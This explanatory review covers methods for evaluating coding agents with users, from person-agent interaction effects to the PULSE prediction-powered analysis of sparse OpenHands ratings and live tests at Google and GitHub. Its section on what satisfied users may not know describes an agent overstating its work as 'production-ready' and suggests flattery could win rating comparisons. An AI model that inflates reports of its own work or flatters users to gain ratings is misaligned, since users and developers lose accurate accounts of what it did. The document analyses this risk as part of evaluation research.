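If beginners average 80 points with agent A and 60 with agent B, while experts average 70 with A and 90 with B, an additive model fitted to equal numbers of each group would rate the agents as equally good. A would lead by 77 to 69 if 70% of the participants were beginners, and B would lead by 81 to 73 if 70% were experts. Either ranking could mislead a developer whose customers are a different mix. Giving each group its better agent would produce an average of 83 in the first case and 87 in the second.

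To detect this, the tester adds a term for the fit between a person and an agent:

y = s_A + s_H + δ_HA + ε

In the table, δ is +10 for beginners with A and experts with B, and −10 for the other two combinations. The usual test compares A's advantage in the two groups:

(80 − 60) − (70 − 90) = 40

If skills simply added up, the result would be 0, apart from noise.

Estimating how well a particular person and agent fit together requires repeated sessions between them, because one good session could be luck. CollabSkill had 465 possible person-agent pairs but only 386 sessions, too few to separate fit from luck. Riedl and Weidmann included a term for this kind of fit in their model, but they could not estimate it because each participant used only one AI model.

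Fit between agents and groups of people is easier to estimate, because each group pools many sessions. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) estimated this fit using the 1,258 people who had made advertisements with an agent. Each agent's prompt gave it a randomly chosen personality, high or low on each of five traits, and the participants had filled in a short personality test. Several combinations of human and agent personality affected the quality of the ads. The largest effect was that extraverted people made ads 0.39 standard deviations worse with an agent prompted to be conscientious. Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted agent.

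These effects come from prompts designed to create different personalities, and differences between ordinary products may matter less. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much weaker Llama model was about the same for people of low and high ability. A tester should therefore choose a few groups in advance that matter to the product, such as people who have and haven't used a terminal, instead of searching through every trait for a difference.

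Estimating an interaction also takes more data than ranking the agents. With four equal groups of sessions, the difference between A's advantage for beginners and its advantage for experts has twice the standard error of the overall difference between the agents. For 386 sessions with a standard deviation of 23 points, the interaction's 95% margin of error is about ±9 points. The 40-point interaction in the table would be obvious. If A were 4 points better for beginners and B were 4 points better for experts, the interaction would be 8 points, and a study of this size would miss it more often than not.

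## Comparing agents in live use when few people leave ratings

A working product can supply thousands of sessions with real users, far more than most controlled studies can include, but few of those users rate their sessions. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, present PULSE, a method for comparing versions of an agent when most ratings are missing. They tried it on the web platform of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

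### Random assignment inside the product

OpenHands randomly assigns one version of the agent to each new conversation. The conversation keeps that version if the user returns to it later, but the user's next conversation may get a different one. Each time the agent stops after a stretch of work, the chat window shows a prompt to rate that work from one to five stars. If someone rates several stretches in a session, PULSE averages the ratings.

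The study covered about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Users rated only 1,747 sessions (about 5%), and the average rating was 4.07. With 5% of sessions rated, a developer needs about 3,000 sessions per version to collect 150 ratings, the minimum Chen and colleagues set. Each comparison ran for two to three weeks.

Assigning each conversation, rather than each person, to a version lets the same user provide data on both versions. But it also allows carry-over, where experience with one version affects how a person uses the other, so a product that people use every day should keep each person on one version.

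### Using the sessions without ratings

PULSE trains a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features. Six come straight from the session record: the number of user messages and five actions in git, the tool programmers use to save and share versions of their code. A language model labels the other nine, which include the user's mood, the type of task, and whether the agent misunderstood the request.

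Treating these predictions as real ratings would be risky, because the model may be wrong in a consistent direction. Prediction-powered inference uses them only to adjust the average of the real ratings:

estimate = mean real rating + λ · (mean prediction on unrated sessions − mean prediction on rated sessions)

Suppose the real ratings average 4.0. The model's predictions average 3.9 for the rated sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With a weight λ of 0.5, the estimate is

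4.0 + 0.5 × (3.7 − 3.9) = 3.9.

The rated sessions look slightly better than the rest, so PULSE lowers the estimate. It calculates the estimate this way for each version of the agent and then takes the difference.

A model that always predicts half a star too much raises both predicted averages equally, so the error cancels. Even random guesses add no bias if the rated sessions are a random sample, because the two predicted averages then differ only by chance. They do add noise, and *PPI++* (2023) introduced an adjustable weight to limit it. The most precise estimate comes from

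λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)],

where Y is the real rating, f is the predicted rating, and n and N are the numbers of rated and unrated sessions. If the predictions have nothing to do with the ratings, the covariance is zero and the estimate is just the average of the real ratings.

### When the people who rate are different

The more serious problem is that people choose whether to leave a rating. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on housing data. All of them, including a plain average of the known values, gave biased estimates when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself.

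Suppose two agents are equally good: 80% of each agent's users would give it five stars and 20% would give it two, so the true average is 4.4. With agent A, 5% of happy users and 5% of unhappy users leave a rating, so its ratings also average 4.4. Agent B's failures take so long that people close the page, so only 1% of its unhappy users leave a rating, while 5% of its happy users still do. Its average rises to 4.86, and B appears to be almost half a star better.

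Predictions can correct part of this bias if bad sessions look different in the record. In the worked example, the gap of 0.2 between the two predicted averages could be due to chance or to people tending not to rate worse sessions. If people do tend not to rate worse sessions and the predicted gap is accurate, the true average is about 3.8. A weight of 0.5 then removes only half the bias, because the formula for λ assumes that the gap is due to chance.

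Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. The only sizeable difference was that rated sessions had more user messages. If you picked one session of each kind at random, the rated one would have more messages about two times in three. The other features were similar, which is reassuring but doesn't show that users who left no rating would have given similar ratings. A developer could find out more by choosing a few hundred sessions at random and paying those users to rate them. The developer could also compare response rates for the two versions of the agent, since a large difference would suggest that the agent affects who responds.

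### The effects of the model, a visible plan and memory

Chen and colleagues tested two model changes and two changes to the software around the model. In the plan test, the agent wrote a task list for complicated jobs, showed it to the user and updated it as it worked. In the memory test, the software summarised older parts of the conversation after 80 steps instead of 120, which saves about half a cent per step. The table gives the difference in satisfaction, with 95% intervals.

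| Change | Real ratings only | With predictions | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

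(The paper's text gives slightly larger effects for the two model changes, 5.86% and −7.83%.) If these are percentages of the average rating, a 5% difference is about 0.2 stars.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the cheaper memory setting does not make users less satisfied. The interval for the difference in satisfaction is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes differences larger than either model change produced.

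Chen and colleagues also use the session features to explain the ratings. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4, which they take as a sign that people gave up earlier with GPT-5. But when the plan was visible, the average was lower by nearly the same amount, 13.2 messages instead of 19.2, and ratings were higher. The number of messages is a poor measure of engagement because a short conversation can mean either that the user gave up or that the agent needed less help.

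### Whether the intervals are too narrow

On average, the predictions made the intervals 39.5% narrower. That is surprising for a model whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much improvement to expect. When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones,

interval width with predictions / width without = √(1 − ρ²),

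where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. With ρ = 0.29, the intervals should be about 4% narrower. Narrowing them by 40% takes a correlation of 0.8.

The reported results came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Chen and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a simpler method. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.24, and it narrowed the intervals by 3% to 5.5%, roughly what the formula predicts.

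The likely explanation is overfitting. A random forest can come close to memorising the sessions it trained on. If PULSE uses those same sessions to correct the predictions, the predictions will match the real ratings much better than they would in new sessions, and the method will give the predictions too much weight. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes intervals too narrow. Chen and colleagues used held-out sessions to measure their models' accuracy, but they do not mention using held-out predictions to estimate the effects.

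*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a standard remedy called cross-prediction. The developer divides the rated sessions into, say, five parts, and predicts the ratings in each part with a model trained on the other four. The developer can then use every rated session for both training and correction, but no model predicts a rating it was trained on.

If the intervals were only 4% narrower than those from real ratings alone, GPT-5's lower rating would still be clear, but the advantages of Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of showing a plan could both be due to chance. With such a weak predictor, a developer would gain more by getting more people to leave ratings, since raising the response rate from 5% to 6% would narrow the intervals by about 9%.

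### User ratings and seven coding benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks would have predicted the ratings. They sorted sessions by task type, matched each type to a benchmark, and compared the change in user ratings with the change in benchmark score. All figures are in percent.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4: users / benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: users / benchmark |
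|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2 / +22.8 | +4.0 / +21.8 |
| Repairing failed automatic checks | +20.0 / −4.4 | +24.1 / +28.9 |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +15.7 / +12.4 | +7.5 / +1.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +14.1 / +9.7 | −6.1 / +15.8 |
| Research | +11.6 / 0.0 | −7.8 / +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 / +2.3 | −4.6 / −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6 / −5.5 | −17.9 / +19.0 |

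The reported correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.66 for the first pair of models. For the second pair, it is −0.18 in the table and −0.11 in the text, but the seven printed rows give about +0.30. Without the row on failed automatic checks, the correlation is about −0.35, so its sign depends on one type of task.

Seven points are too few to measure a correlation well. Even the correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. The user figures are also uncertain, because some come from as few as 35 ratings. If each agent had 35 ratings, with a typical standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the margin of error on a difference would be about ±14%. Only two of the seven user differences for the second pair are larger than that.

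The overall result is better evidence that benchmarks and users can disagree. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users gave it lower ratings, and the difference in ratings was clear even without the predictions. CollabSkill's ranking of agents also changed when people worked with them, though it scored finished files rather than user satisfaction. All three models in the OpenHands tests date from 2025, so these results don't show which current model users would prefer.

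### Live tests by other groups

In a larger experiment at Google, the same model did better both on a benchmark and in live use, but by different margins. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 with a version trained further on Google's own code in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*. They randomly assigned 29,000 developers to one of the two models without telling them which, and analysed seven working days of use, mostly with a coding agent. The specialised model scored 5% higher on the software-repair benchmark SWE-benchVerified. In live use, the share of its accepted code that remained in the final submission was 16.8% higher. Developers using it also submitted 11% to 14% more code changes made with the agent.

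SWE-bench Verified uses public code, so it could hardly have shown the full benefit of training on Google's internal libraries. Some developers in the live comparison group looked for ways to get the specialised model back, so the live figures partly reflect their reaction to losing a tool they already had. Kini and colleagues also count a 23% drop in conversational turns as a gain in efficiency, whereas Chen and colleagues treated a similar drop as a sign of lost interest.

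Results from GitHub Copilot give less support for benchmarks. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) covers the short edits that Copilot suggests while a programmer types, a simpler product than an agent. It reports full live experiments on 20 candidate models, with users assigned at random. After correction for the number of comparisons, no correlation between benchmark scores and live results was statistically significant. But the candidates were split between two phases of development, with about ten in each, so only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

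The most promising of the five benchmarks used records of suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected. Candidates with better scores on it tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed in live use, with correlations of −0.71 in one phase and −0.45 in the other.

Two candidates met the team's targets on the benchmarks and in live experiments, but further testing showed that they interrupted too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. The interface also had a large effect. Preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissals by 22.4% with the same model. A live test therefore compares whole products, so a developer who changes the model and the interface together can't tell which change users responded to.

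Some offline tests seem able to predict live results if their developers build them to. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluator for AI assistants that predicts whether a change will increase user engagement. Its developers stopped adjusting it before running the live experiments that tested it. Its F1 score was 25.7 points higher than that of the best of five evaluators already in use. But engagement is a questionable goal for an agent, since people may also spend longer with one that keeps failing.

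An evaluator trained only on benchmarks can be useless in live work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained models to judge recordings of coding agents. Those trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance at identifying which real sessions had produced code that programmers kept.

### What a satisfied user may not know

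An OpenHands user gives a rating as soon as the agent stops, often before trying the result. In one example of the interface, the agent has just built a login system and calls its work "thoroughly tested" and "production-ready" in its closing message. The request for stars appears directly underneath. Someone who can't read the code may well give five stars because of that message. If the developer's goal is to raise the average rating, an agent that praises its own work or flatters the user could win the comparison without writing better code.

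If an agent builds a login system that stores passwords insecurely, the flaw may come to light months after the user rates the work. The people whose passwords leak never used the agent, so their losses don't affect its score. Chen and colleagues found that satisfied users were more likely to save and share their code, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

What people do with the work afterwards can add to the ratings. Wang, Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PULSE, measure code survival:

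code survival = agent's lines still present in the final merged version / all lines the agent wrote

Code survival could be calculated for only 4% of stretches of work, so it is about as scarce as ratings. It allows more time for problems to appear, but insecure code also survives if nobody notices the flaw. Finding severe defects requires separate security tests and a record of later repairs.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) similarly scores AI tools that comment on proposed code changes by how developers on GitHub respond to the comments, without asking for ratings. Its ranking of the tools by precision, the share of comments that are worthwhile, agreed with a ranking based on expert judgements of 50 code changes.

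In education, developers can measure learning instead of satisfaction. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a tutor whose developers judge each change partly by whether students get the next exercise right. They now use offline tests to check that a change is fit to show to students, and live experiments of one or two weeks to decide whether to keep it. The offline tests had only about 100 examples, and scores soon rose above 80%, after which the tests could no longer detect improvements.

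### Live comparisons and controlled studies

A live comparison is more realistic than a controlled study because people do their own work, when and for as long as they like. But, as in any test with existing users, the results may not apply to people who avoid the product or have stopped using it.

The developer also has less control than in a controlled study. Random assignment balances task difficulty between versions, at least in a large test, but the developer has no answer key and no record of what people do outside the product. It is also hard to compare users with people working without AI, since users came for the agent. Controlled studies can include a group without AI, though METR's developer trials show that people may refuse to join it.

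Live sessions cost less per person because nobody pays the participants. Conversations in the two OpenHands model tests cost between $2.62 and $3.05 on average, so the 3,000 needed for 150 ratings would cost about $9,000 in model use. The product's operator would have spent much of that anyway. *REAP* (2026), which describes a way to build benchmarks from real coding sessions, lists the other drawbacks as weeks of waiting, engineers' time, and the risk of giving users a worse agent.

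Shadow deployment avoids that risk by running a new version on the same requests as the current one without showing users its output. This can catch crashes and obvious errors, but it can't show how people would have replied to the new version, so the two conversations can't be compared fairly beyond the first request.

Consent is weaker in live tests than in controlled studies, where participants normally know what the study involves and can decline or leave. OpenHands users had opted in to the collection and analysis of statistical data, which is more than many products ask for, but that consent did not cover trying an agent that might be worse. Developers should tell users that versions vary and let them return to the standard one. They should also decide in advance which problems, such as deleted files or leaked data, will end the test early, because waiting for enough ratings could expose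 thousands of people to the same fault.
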